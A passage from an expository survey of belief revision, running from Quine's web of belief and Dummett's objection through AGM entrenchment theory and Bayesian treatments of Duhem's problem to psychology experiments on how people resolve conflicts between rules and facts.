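According to Carlson, the loss is hard to bear because people use logical laws. If a mathematician accepts a theorem because she has proved it, she relies on every principle in the proof. If she rejects one of them, she must find another proof, find another reason to believe the theorem, or give it up. Carlson's example is a group of French mathematicians in the early twentieth century who opposed the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each, even without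 a rule for picking. Ernst Zermelo pointed out that proofs of their own most important theorems appeared to depend on it.

Logic also connects theory to observation. Few biologists deduce their principles from laws of logic, but they need logic to work out what those principles imply for an experiment. A biologist who kept her principles but rejected logic would have no way to test them. Carlson calls this position unstable rather than contradictory. The biologist has not asserted anything of the form "P and not P", but she can no longer explain how the statements she keeps could be true.

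Obviousness doesn't explain what makes a belief central. Quine later explained our attachment to logic partly by saying that its truths are obvious, because children learn to assent to them as they learn words such as "and" and "not". Carlson replies that "there have been black dogs" is equally obvious but not at all central, and that some laws of set theory are far from obvious, yet mathematicians are very reluctant to give them up.

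### Using logic to revise logic

Quine thought that people might revise even a law of logic, but they would have to argue for the revision. If a physicist uses a law L in her argument for dropping L, she can no longer rely on that step if she succeeds. Jerrold Katz pressed this difficulty in *Realistic Rationalism* (1998). A conflict between theory and observation gives us a reason to change something only because both cannot be true. Every argument for revising a belief therefore relies on the law of non-contradiction, including any argument for revising that law.

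The difficulty is smaller for excluded middle. Intuitionists, who reject it as a general law, use a logic that is strictly weaker than classical logic. They can argue against excluded middle using only steps that their opponents also accept, and they can keep all those steps if they win. If an argument against a law L does use L, the physicist can treat it like a proof by contradiction, in which she assumes L, reasons with it, and reaches an unacceptable result. She can't cite this argument once she has abandoned L, but she can use the logic she now accepts to check whether her new system predicts more and needs fewer special exceptions.

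The law of non-contradiction is harder to revise than most laws of logic, because a person who gave it up altogether would have no reason to be troubled by failed predictions. Even so, a few philosophers, notably Graham Priest, believe that some contradictions are true, such as the one produced by "this sentence is false", and reject nearly all others. Katz's argument counts against discarding the law entirely but seems much weaker against restricting it.

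Quine's claim that logical laws are just more statements in the system has a further problem. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts A and "if A then B" but refuses to conclude B. Achilles gets him to accept that if both of those are true then B is true, and the tortoise still refuses. Adding statements never produces an inference, a point Quine himself had used in 1936 against the idea that logic is true by convention. This suggests that a person's logic lies partly in how they move from one belief to another. To revise it, they would have to change a habit of inference as well as a belief, and the old habit could easily survive in someone who sincerely denies the law.

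### Dummett's objection

Quine places factual statements at the edge of the system, in direct contact with experience, and logic and mathematics at the centre, connected to experience only through the rest of the system. If logic sits permanently at the centre, he may have brought back the analytic-synthetic distinction he set out to abolish. Toy (2023) recounts the history of this objection in *Quine’ın Çevre-Merkez Modeli Üzerine Bir İnceleme*, a review of Quine's model. Michael Dummett concluded in 1974 that Quine's side should accept the distinction after all.

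Quine's defenders can reply that the change from his centre to his edge is gradual, and that people may revise statements in either. Toy reports that Gila Sher finds neither reply sufficient, because Carnap, who defended the analytic-synthetic distinction, could say the same. Carnap didn't insist on a sharp boundary either, and he thought that we choose to describe space as three-dimensional and could choose four dimensions if experience made that more convenient.

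Sher traces the trouble to the assumption that each kind of statement has a permanent place. She keeps the distinction between centre and edge, because she thinks only the edge keeps the web in contact with reality, but she lets a statement's position shift with context. A law of logic can then be central in most inquiries and peripheral in another. For example, a builder relies on Euclid's geometry without question, while an astronomer measuring how starlight bends near the Sun may be testing whether it holds there.

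Toy objects that even if no belief has a permanent place, the places themselves remain, one open to experience and one closed to it, and a defender of analyticity could make that distinction depend on context too. Toy proposes instead that the outer layer consists of something other than beliefs, such as states of the nervous system, which affect the web as a whole. This removes the suspect boundary between beliefs, but it makes it harder to explain Quine's plainest observation, that a walk down Elm Street changes beliefs about Elm Street. Toy's model needs some account of why the walk changes those beliefs and not others.

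Dummett's objection is strongest if "central" means "far from experience" and much weaker if it means "disruptive to give up". The conservation of energy is central in the second sense, though hardly anyone thinks it is true by virtue of meaning, while almost nothing depends on "No bachelor is married", which is analytic if anything is. Carlson argues similarly on Quine's behalf that the analytic-synthetic distinction fails to separate statements of great importance to the system from trivial ones. On this reading, we should also expect Sher's shifting positions, since how much depends on a belief varies with what people are trying to do.

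### Hinges, hard cores and frameworks

Like Quine, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Imre Lakatos and Michael Friedman thought that people hold some beliefs fixed while they test others, but they disagreed with him about why.

Wittgenstein's reason appears in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life. G. E. Moore had tried to answer sceptics by insisting that he knew, for example, that he had two hands. Wittgenstein thought Moore was wrong to call this knowledge, because in ordinary circumstances no evidence he could offer is more certain than the fact that he has hands. He compared such propositions to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. A historian who checks the date of a battle does not also check whether the Earth existed at the time, and if she doubted that, no document could help her. Wittgenstein's belief about his own name is also a hinge for him.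 No theory rests on it, but if he could be wrong about his name, he would hardly know what to trust.

Hinges can change. Wittgenstein also treated it as certain that nobody had been to the Moon, because nothing in the physics of his day suggested how anyone could get there. His notes came out in 1969, the year of the first landing. He compared our fixed convictions to a riverbed, which guides the water but shifts over time. The comparison seems to fit this case, since a new technology changed what people took for granted.

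In a 1970 essay, Lakatos described scientists as working within research programmes, each with a hard core of principles they decide not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they adjust when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, while the assumption that a planet such as Neptune existed belonged to the belt. Protecting the core is reasonable as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which succeed. If the adjustments only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating.

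One of Lakatos's cases is William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples for such results, and for a long time this looked like a poor excuse. Physicists later found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemical purification could not separate. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may degenerate, so his standards never require a scientist to abandon it. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admit how badly it is doing.

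Friedman argued that some principles are central because others can't be tested without them. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, the rate of change of velocity at an instant, which Newton needed the calculus to define. Without the calculus the second law has no precise meaning, and without the laws of motion nobody can use a planet's path to measure the force on it. *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) calls such principles constitutive. Friedman thought an experiment could test the law of gravitation but could not directly test the mathematics and mechanics that give the law its content. In his view, scientists change those only in a revolution, when somebody builds a new framework.

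He also argued against Quine. If beliefs differ only in how entrenched they are, the calculus should have been more entrenched than the laws of motion that depended on it, but both were new in Newton's time. Carlson accepts this as an argument against measuring centrality by familiarity, but not as an argument against Quine, because beliefs in Quine's web can also depend on one another. Carlson also doesn't think the calculus is untestable just because the laws of motion depend on it. If scientists can't see how an experiment could count against the calculus, that may be only because they have no alternative to it.

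### What each account predicts

An argument can challenge a belief without any new observation. To find the slope of y = x², an early user of the calculus added a small amount o to x and computed ((x + o)² − x²)/o = 2x + o. He then dropped the remaining o and got 2x. George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that the division requires o to be nonzero, while the last step treats it as zero. Mathematicians had no fully satisfactory answer until Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass rebuilt the subject on limits in the nineteenth century, but very few gave up the calculus in the meantime.

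All four accounts allow for this, but they differ about what would have changed the mathematicians' minds. On Quine's account, they kept the calculus because too much of physics depended on it, and they could reasonably assume that Berkeley's puzzle had a solution they hadn't found. They would have given up the calculus more readily if someone had offered a substitute that preserved most of the results. Similarly, people faced with contrary evidence will first blame whatever is easiest to change, and their resistance should increase with the number of beliefs they would have to revise.

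Lakatos would say that the mathematicians' confidence depends on how well the wider programme is doing. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut used Newtonian mechanics to predict when Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun, and was right to within about a month. While such successes continue, scientists can set an unanswered argument aside for later and deal with contrary evidence by adjusting the belt. After a long run of failures and excuses, people should start to find the same argument persuasive, even if just as many beliefs depend on the core as before.

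Friedman would expect scientists to keep the calculus, despite a failed prediction or Berkeley's argument, as long as they had no rival framework. Contrary evidence would lead them to change laws stated within the framework, and a good argument against the framework would lead them to look for a new one. He would expect any change of framework to be large and fairly sudden.

Wittgenstein's account of hinges, by contrast, suggests that people will doubt evidence against a hinge and assume that a clever argument against it contains a trick. A stronger argument should make little difference, because they weren't weighing the belief against its rivals.

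The difference between Quine and Wittgenstein is clearer in the case of Emily's name than in the case of the calculus. Suppose a stranger gives Emily an argument that her name is Ann, and she can't find the flaw. On both accounts, she will keep believing that her name is Emily. On Quine's account, she does so because being named Ann would leave her passport, and the fact that people have always called her Emily, unexplained. A story that explained them, such as an adoption with forged papers, should therefore make her much less resistant. If her name is a hinge in Wittgenstein's sense, she will at first find that story as incredible as the argument, and will wonder what is wrong with the stranger.

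## Formal accounts of which belief gives way

Quine, Wittgenstein, Lakatos and Friedman each explained why people hold on to certain beliefs, but none gave a procedure for deciding which belief to give up when new information contradicts existing ones. Logicians and Bayesians have tried to supply one. The logicians rank beliefs and remove the lowest-ranked of those that cause the conflict. Bayesians give each claim a probability and calculate how far the new information lowers it.

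### AGM theory

The standard logical theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. It represents a person's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have noticed.

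A person can change K in three ways. In the definitions below, Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X, and "revision" has a narrower meaning than usual.

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. The result is K ÷ p.
- Revision adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. The result is K ∗ p.

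The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. Someone who learns that a shop is closed first stops believing that it is open, and then adds the belief that it is closed. Contraction is the hard step, because the belief that the shop is open may follow from several others together, and logic doesn't determine which of them to drop. AGM theorists appeal to minimal change, which for them means giving up as few beliefs as possible.

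In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed that an ordering of beliefs by entrenchment should settle what goes. They wrote p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q" and imposed five conditions:

1. Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
2. Dominance: if p entails q, then p ≤ q. A person can't drop q and keep p, because q would follow again, but they may be able to drop p and keep q.
3. Conjunctiveness: p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. Anyone who gives up "p and q" has to give up p or q. Together with Dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker half.
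4. Minimality: if K is consistent, then p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q. Sentences the person doesn't believe are at the bottom of the ordering.
5. Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth. Nothing else can be at the top.

The earlier lake example can illustrate this ordering. Suppose someone believes that sharks live only in the ocean or in water they can reach from it (G), that no river or channel links the lake to the ocean (L), and that their friend Bill is always right about which fish he has seen (W). These beliefs entail that Bill won't report seeing a shark in the lake, so K contains that prediction too. Bill then reports seeing one (R).

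Let the ranking be W < L < G. The conjunction of all three is as entrenched as W, its weakest member. It entails ¬R, so by Dominance ¬R is at least as entrenched as W. Suppose it is no more entrenched than that, because the person had no other reason to expect Bill not to report a shark. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the rule for revising:

K ∗ R = Cn({q : ¬R < q} ∪ {R})

In words, the person keeps every sentence more entrenched than ¬R, adds R, and then adds everything that follows. L and G stay, and together with R they entail that W is false, so the person concludes that Bill made a mistake. If Bill is a marine biologist, the ranking might be L < W < G instead. By the same rule, the person then keeps W and G and concludes that the lake connects to the sea.

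Under AGM, a person always accepts new information. This is harmless when the information is only that Bill said something. But if the input were "there is a shark in this lake", the person would have to believe it, however little they trusted Bill. Some later theories let the person reject new information. In Makinson's screened revision (1997), a person has a set of core beliefs that no input can remove, and rejects any input that contradicts them. These beliefs are more protected than Quine's core, since he thought any belief could be revised.

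The five conditions don't specify where the ranking comes from, so AGM takes the ranking as given, though Quine wanted to explain it. Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so that people would usually keep a law of nature rather than a single fact. But someone who ranked Bill's reliability above the law of gravitation could satisfy all five conditions. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts.

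The ordering also works for only one revision. Suppose the person has decided that the lake connects to the sea, and a surveyor then finds no channel. They must now give up G, W or R. But R was not among their beliefs when they ranked them, and AGM has no rule for where to put it. As Huber explains, the person starts with beliefs and an ordering but ends with only beliefs. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, among others, later proposed rules for revising the ordering along with the beliefs.

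### Two conflicts with Quine

Quine placed highly theoretical statements farther from the edge than statements about particular things. Dominance rules out this order whenever a law entails the particular statement. The law that copper conducts electricity entails that this wire conducts electricity if it is copper. Someone who rejects the statement about this wire has to reject the law too, but they could reject the law because of another wire and still believe the statement about this one. So the law can't be more entrenched than the statement about this wire or any other consequence of the law.

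A follower of Quine can accept this, because failed predictions seldom force a choice between a law and something the law alone entails. If no current flows through the wire, the person can give up the law, the belief that the wire is copper, or the belief that the meter works. None of the three entails another, so the law can still outrank the other two. But dominance does rule out ranking beliefs by generality alone.

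The deeper conflict with Quine is that the formal account makes logic unrevisable. Every sentence entails every logical truth, so by Dominance the logical truths are at the top of the ordering, and by Maximality nothing else is. Logical truths also belong to every belief set, so no contraction can remove them. That includes the law of excluded middle, which Quine gave as an example of a law people might give up. The account is compatible with Quine's view of physics, since it leaves every physical law open to revision.

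To represent someone who gives up excluded middle, a theorist would have to change Cn itself, not just remove a sentence from K. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the AGM postulates would need significant changes for a logic that doesn't include classical propositional logic. In AGM, then, logic is mainly a way of getting from some beliefs to others, much as Carroll's tortoise suggested. That may be a better description of logic than Quine's, but it means AGM can't represent the kind of dispute he had in mind.

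### Is minimal change a good rule?

People often change more of their beliefs than they need to. This is not a problem for AGM because, as Camargo says, the postulates concern rational revision, and anyone who violates them counts as irrational. The more serious objections are that minimal change is not always rational, and that AGM doesn't really require it.

Taken literally, the rule has absurd results. Suppose a person believes p, that a shop is open, and let q be an unrelated claim, such as that the number of stars is even. Because they believe p, they are committed to both "p or q" and "p or not q". If they give up p, they can't keep both, since the two together entail p, but they must keep one to lose as little as possible. If they then learn that p is false, the one they kept entails either q or its negation. Learning that the shop is closed would therefore give them an opinion about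 the number of stars and, by the same reasoning, about everything else.

AGM avoids this by letting a contraction keep only what several of the largest possible remaining sets have in common. The person still keeps enough to satisfy a postulate called Recovery, under which someone who removes a belief and then puts it back regains everything they started with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They learn something that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they also have to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Because of Recovery, they still believe "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", so they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

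The postulates for revision also allow a person to lose beliefs unrelated to the new information. Someone who thought a shop was open and learned that it was closed could forget every other fact they knew and still satisfy all the postulates. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further conditions to protect unrelated beliefs.

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000), Hans Rott argued that theorists profess but don't follow two principles, minimal change and giving up the least entrenched beliefs. The permitted losses support him on the first. On the second, Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, a form of contraction that follows the entrenchment ranking more literally. A person who gives up p also gives up every belief that is no more entrenched than p. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and, more firmly, that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she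 gives up the belief about Shakespeare, she also has to give up the belief about her car. Ordinary AGM contraction lets her keep the belief about the car, but only because it doesn't always remove the less entrenched belief first.

Minimal change might still be worth following if it led people to the truth. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) examines when it does. The paper ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, by how plausible a person finds them. The person believes whatever is true in all the worlds at the front of the ranking. On learning p, a minimal reviser moves the most plausible worlds where p is true to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

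This method can fail even when there are only three possibilities. Suppose a woman wants to know whether only foxes, only badgers or both visit her garden. She can observe visits, but never that an animal doesn't come. To settle on "only foxes" if that is the truth, she must rank it above "both", because every fox she sees fits both possibilities equally well. She must rank "only badgers" above "both" for the same reason. If both animals in fact visit and she sees a fox first, she concludes that only foxes come. When she then sees a badger, she switches to "only badgers", which she ranks as the most plausible possibility that includes badgers. Another fox makes her switch back, and she never reaches "both". If she instead permanently ruled out "only badgers" on seeing a fox, and "only foxes" on seeing a badger, she would reach "both" after seeing one of each.

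Baccini and colleagues also proved that minimal revision succeeds in many other situations. It works whenever some finite set of observations would identify the true possibility for certain, provided the person starts by treating all the possibilities as equally plausible. It also works for any finite number of possibilities if the person can observe both presences and absences. Not all of the paper's results hold when observations may be mistaken. Minimal revision's failure in the woman's case counts against it as a complete rule for inquiry, which Quine never claimed it was. A preference for simpler hypotheses would not help her, since "only foxes" is simpler than "both".

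### Whole theories or explicit beliefs

Some of these problems arise because a belief set contains many statements that nobody would think of as beliefs. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, for example, is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". Many logicians therefore work with belief bases, which list only the beliefs a person holds independently. Everything else follows from the base and is dropped automatically when the base no longer supports it.

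The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe's base contains p and q, while Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q". Their belief sets are identical, because the same sentences follow from both bases. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still thinks that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now thinks she won't.

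Bases also solve the problem about George. If the base contains "George is a mass murderer" but not "If George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", then learning about the shoplifting doesn't restore the belief that he is a mass murderer. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on how a person's beliefs divide into sentences. If two people believe the same things, but one has p and q as separate items in their base and the other has the single item "p and q", only the first can drop p and keep q.

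Writers have often associated belief bases with foundationalism and belief sets with coherentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the comparison, since coherentists hardly think that "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" helps to justify the belief that Paris is the capital. Bases are better for studying centrality because they show which beliefs depend on which others. Bob's belief about the party supports his belief about Smith, while Abe's doesn't, and their belief sets alone don't show this difference. A base can also be a short list, while a belief set is infinite, which matters for programming revision. According to Almeida and Casals, though, AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

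### The Bayesian treatment

A Bayesian can adjust confidence in a belief by degrees instead of simply keeping or dropping it. In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied this approach to Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Let T be the hypothesis, A the auxiliary assumption that the chemists' samples were pure and their measurements accurate, and E the fractional weight they found for chlorine.

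Suppose a chemist gives T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. T and A together rule E out. If T is false, the fraction could take any of a hundred values to two decimal places, so E has a probability of 0.01. If T is true and the measurement is at fault, suppose E has a probability of 0.02. The chemist multiplies the prior probability of each case by the probability of E in that case:

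| Case | Prior probability | Probability of E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. The cases where T is true contribute 0.0072 of that total, so the new probability of T is 0.0072/0.0082, or 0.878. The new probability of A, calculated the same way, is 0.0006/0.0082, or 0.073. The failed prediction has barely changed the probability of the hypothesis, but the auxiliary assumption has gone from fairly probable to very improbable.

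A second chemist gives T a prior probability of only 0.5 and agrees with the first about everything else. The products are then 0.004 for T without A, 0.003 for A without T and 0.002 for neither. The probability of T falls to 0.444 and that of A to 0.333. Both chemists can be reasoning correctly from the same result, but the second now thinks T is probably false.

Howson and Urbach took the approach from Jon Dorling, whose example, published in 1979, concerned the Moon. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained a slow increase in the Moon's speed, and astronomers regarded this as a triumph. Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, later found a mistake in the calculation. Once corrected, it no longer matched the observations. Most astronomers kept their confidence in Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences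 on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling also started with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption. He calculated that the mismatch lowered the theory's probability only to 0.897, but the assumption's to 0.003.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed that Newton's theory survived mainly because its rivals couldn't explain the Moon's motion either, rather than because it started out more probable. When he reversed the starting values, the theory fell only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the assumption fell from 0.9 to 0.067. He estimated that only about 2 per cent of the probability astronomers gave to rivals went to theories that could explain the motion. If all the rivals had explained the observations as well as tidal friction did, the theory would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.13 by his formulas, and the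 assumption only from 0.9 to 0.78. He thought Marx's theory was in this position when workers' living standards rose instead of falling, because most rival theories would have led people to expect the rise.

Michael Strevens (2001) wanted to separate Duhem's problem from everything else that a result might reveal. In his treatment, a person considers only the information that T and A are not both true. The formula, if T and A are independent, is:

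P(T | not both) = P(T)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T)P(A))

This gives different answers from the full calculation for the two chemists:

| | Before | After E | After learning only that T and A are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chemist, T | 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.783 |
| First chemist, A | 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| Second chemist, T | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.286 |
| Second chemist, A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.429 |

For the second chemist, the two methods give different answers about which claim is now more probable, because Strevens's formula leaves out the fact that E is twice as probable if T is true and A is false as it is if T is false. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that his simplification is much stronger than it looks, and Strevens defended it. A later comparison of the two models, *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, also favours Dorling's. Strevens's formula seems useful for showing how much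 of the drop in probability comes from the failed prediction alone. Someone deciding what to believe should use all the evidence the result provides, which requires the full calculation.

### What the calculation leaves out

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that such calculations describe how scientists assigned blame without justifying it. Swapping the numbers for T and A would shift the blame to the theory, and Bayes's theorem doesn't show which numbers are right. She also thinks the fall to 0.003 is more than the evidence supported. The astronomers had only weak evidence that tidal friction was negligible, so the anomaly gave them no good reason to reject Newton's theory. But to conclude that tidal friction was responsible, they needed separate evidence from a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

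The objection is sound against the starting probabilities but weaker against the 2 per cent figure, which was a guess based on physics. Dorling explains that most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they couldn't produce a steady acceleration. Rivals in which gravity takes time to travel did produce one, but it was usually far too large. Mayo's opponents could cite this as the kind of evidence she asks for.

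Like AGM, the Bayesian treatment can't represent someone who revises logic. It assigns logical truths a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower.

It also gives no direct support to Quine's explanation of why people protect the core, because the calculation for Prout's hypothesis doesn't include how many other beliefs depend on T. Suppose ten thousand other claims are probable if T is true and improbable if it is false, and E affects their probability only by changing T's. If the first chemist adds them all to the calculation and T's probability still starts at 0.9, it still ends at 0.878, and the other claims become slightly less probable too.

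A follower of Quine could answer that a theory with many connections has usually passed many tests, which is why people give it a high probability to begin with. That is probably true of Newton's theory. But then the evidence is what protects the theory, and an isolated claim with equally good evidence and equally weak rivals would be just as hard to dislodge. For Quine, the upheaval that giving up a belief would cause is itself a reason to keep it. A Bayesian can agree that the upheaval would be unwelcome, but that doesn't make the belief more probable.

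## How people revise conflicting beliefs

AGM and the Bayesian calculation describe how a rational person would revise conflicting beliefs, but only once someone supplies a ranking or a set of probabilities. To find out what people do, psychologists have given them a general rule and a particular fact, added information that contradicts what follows from the two, and observed which belief people gave up.

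### Rules and particular facts

When a rule conflicts with an observation, there are reasonable arguments for keeping either one. A rule may sum up long experience, and scientists often discard an outlying measurement to save a regularity. But people can also be more certain of an observation than of any rule drawn from observations. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, described both intuitions and tested them on 120 students. In one problem, Pylons (a kind of alien) live in any ancient ruin that has a protective force field, and no Pylons live in the tallest ruin. This implies that the tallest ruin has no force field, but the students then learned that it has one. They had to accept this and choose one of three revised sets of beliefs.

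Across all the problems, the students kept the rule and gave up the particular fact only 22 per cent of the time. But two of the three options rejected the rule, so students choosing at random would have kept it a third of the time, and the preference for rejecting it seems weaker than the 22 per cent suggests. A later experiment with 35 students is more convincing, because one of its problems had only two options. The rule in that problem was that if a photography club receives student fees and charges dues, it admits non-students. The club in question did both, but its by-laws excluded non-students. The students rejected the rule in 82 per cent of choices.

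The later experiment also gives some evidence that people treat beliefs as connected. In another problem, the students could infer one conclusion from their beliefs, and a second conclusion from the first. They then learned that the first was false. In 81 per cent of choices they marked the second as uncertain, although nothing had contradicted it and keeping it would have meant changing fewer beliefs. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people may pay more attention to which beliefs depend on which than to how many beliefs they change.

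Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, found that the preference for giving up the rule may have little to do with the rule's generality. They told 80 business students in Paris a story about a traveller exploring a planet. One informant says that Klingons and Bagors do not both live in a certain city, and another says that Klingons live there. The traveller then sees Bagors in the city. Students questioned the first statement 46 times and the second 18 times, even though both are about a single city. Politzer and Carles thought people might suspect the first simply because it is more complex and so has more ways to be wrong. Over the whole experiment, students called a statement uncertain in 78 per cent of their choices and false in 17 per cent.

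In a second experiment, Politzer and Carles varied how plausible the rule was. "If the teacher is absent, the lecture will be cancelled" is plausible, while "if a chair is lacking, the lecture will be cancelled" is not. Thirty-six psychology students revised the implausible rules 91 per cent of the time but the plausible ones only 44 per cent. When the rule was plausible, they revised the particular fact slightly more often than the rule.

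### Asking people to explain the conflict

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, chose everyday rules about as plausible as Politzer and Carles's better ones. In their first experiment, 62 people recruited online each worked through nine scenarios, three of each type:

- **Type I** has one rule and one fact. Sugary drinks give you energy, and this drink contains sugar, but it doesn't give you energy.
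- **Type II** has a second rule, which the new information leaves alone. Worried people find it hard to concentrate, worried people have insomnia, and Alice was worried, but she had no difficulty concentrating.
- **Type III** has two rules, and the new information conflicts with both. A struck match produces light, a struck match gives off smoke, and Mary struck a match, but there was no light or smoke.

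The researchers told participants to treat the last statement as a known fact and asked them to explain it. If an explanation implied that the particular fact was wrong (perhaps Mary never struck the match), the researchers coded it as a minimal revision. If it implied that a rule was wrong or had an exception (perhaps the match was wet), they coded it as non-minimal, reasoning that a rule contains more information than a single fact. They acknowledged that this is not the classical notion of minimal change, and that a standard theory of belief bases would accept either revision. They could classify 89 per cent of the responses. Of those, 83 per cent changed a rule and 17 per cent changed the fact, with little difference between the three types.

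In the second experiment, 60 new participants read the same scenarios, each with an explanation based on the answers from the first. The researchers said the explanation came from a trustworthy source and asked which statements participants would keep, discard or alter. This time 86 per cent of the classified revisions were non-minimal, meaning they changed a rule or more than two statements. But every explanation described a condition under which the rule fails. The researchers had in effect told participants that the rule had exceptions, so it is unsurprising that most of them changed it.

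The third experiment, with another 60 people, changed the definition of "minimal". A revision now counted as non-minimal only if it changed more statements than consistency required, which meant more than one in Types I and II and more than two in Type III. The experiment also replaced each rule with several specific ones. The sugar rule, for example, became four rules about whether orange juice and cola give energy to Tom and to Sarah. Participants learned that orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. Giving up only the rule about Tom and orange juice would remove the contradiction.

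| Experiment | What counted as non-minimal | Non-minimal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explanation that changes a rule | 83% |
| 2 | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 86% |
| 3 | Changing more statements than consistency requires | 67% |

Someone who changed one rule would count as non-minimal in the second experiment but minimal in the third, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people became more conservative. On average, they changed 2.1 statements in Type I, 2.9 in Type II and 3.8 in Type III.

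Vasileiou and colleagues take these extra changes as evidence that people revise more than they need to. But at least some of the changes probably reflect connections between beliefs, since people were applying the explanation to other cases. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so a participant who works this out has good reason to change the rule about cola too. That second change isn't needed to resolve the contradiction, but it may be needed to account for everything the participant has just learned.

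The two sets of results for plausible rules still differ widely. Politzer and Carles's students revised these rules 44 per cent of the time, while 83 per cent of the explanations in the first of the newer experiments changed a rule. The difference in tasks seems the most likely reason. Asking why a match didn't light prompts people to look for a cause, such as damp. Politzer and Carles's students had to choose whether the rule or the fact was false or uncertain, and none of their four options let them keep the rule with an exception.

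### Whether an exception changes a rule or protects it

Suppose someone believed that a match lights if it is struck, and now believes only that it lights if it is struck and is not wet. The old rule entails the new one but not the reverse, so the new rule is weaker. By this standard the person has revised the rule, and Vasileiou and colleagues coded such answers that way.

But hardly anyone believes that every struck match lights. A person who took the rule to mean that struck matches light under normal conditions can keep it unchanged and drop the auxiliary assumption that this match was dry. Le Verrier protected Newton's laws in a similar way, by supposing that there was an unseen planet. Someone who took the rule to cover every struck match might also write "the match was wet", so the answer would not show which way a person had understood the rule.

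People's later predictions might show whether they have kept a rule or lost confidence in it. Someone who has only made an exception for wet matches will still expect the next dry one to light, while someone who has lost confidence in the rule will not. Vasileiou and colleagues argue that rejecting a rule removes the support for everything else people inferred from it. That is true of outright rejection, but an exception for wet matches removes only the conclusions about wet matches. Their coding puts both responses in the same category, so 83 per cent is not the proportion of answers that abandoned the rule, and it could include many that kept the rule by adding an exception. However, a rule with enough exceptions predicts very little.

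How easily people can think of exceptions also affects what they give up. According to Politzer and Carles, Elio later found that people tended to keep a causal rule and give up the particular fact when few conditions could make the rule fail, but to give up the rule and keep the fact when many could.

### When people can reject the evidence

All these experimenters meant participants to accept the new information. In ordinary life people can doubt it, or take no notice. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, distinguished seven things a person may do when data conflict with their theory:

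1. **Ignore the data.** Aristotle, Bacon and Descartes all wrote that hot water freezes faster than cold. After the development of thermodynamics the claim vanished from the scientific literature, until a Tanzanian school student rediscovered it.
2. **Reject the data.** Two pupils who thought heavy objects fall faster saw a heavy and a light block land together. They decided that the difference was too small to see over a one-metre drop.
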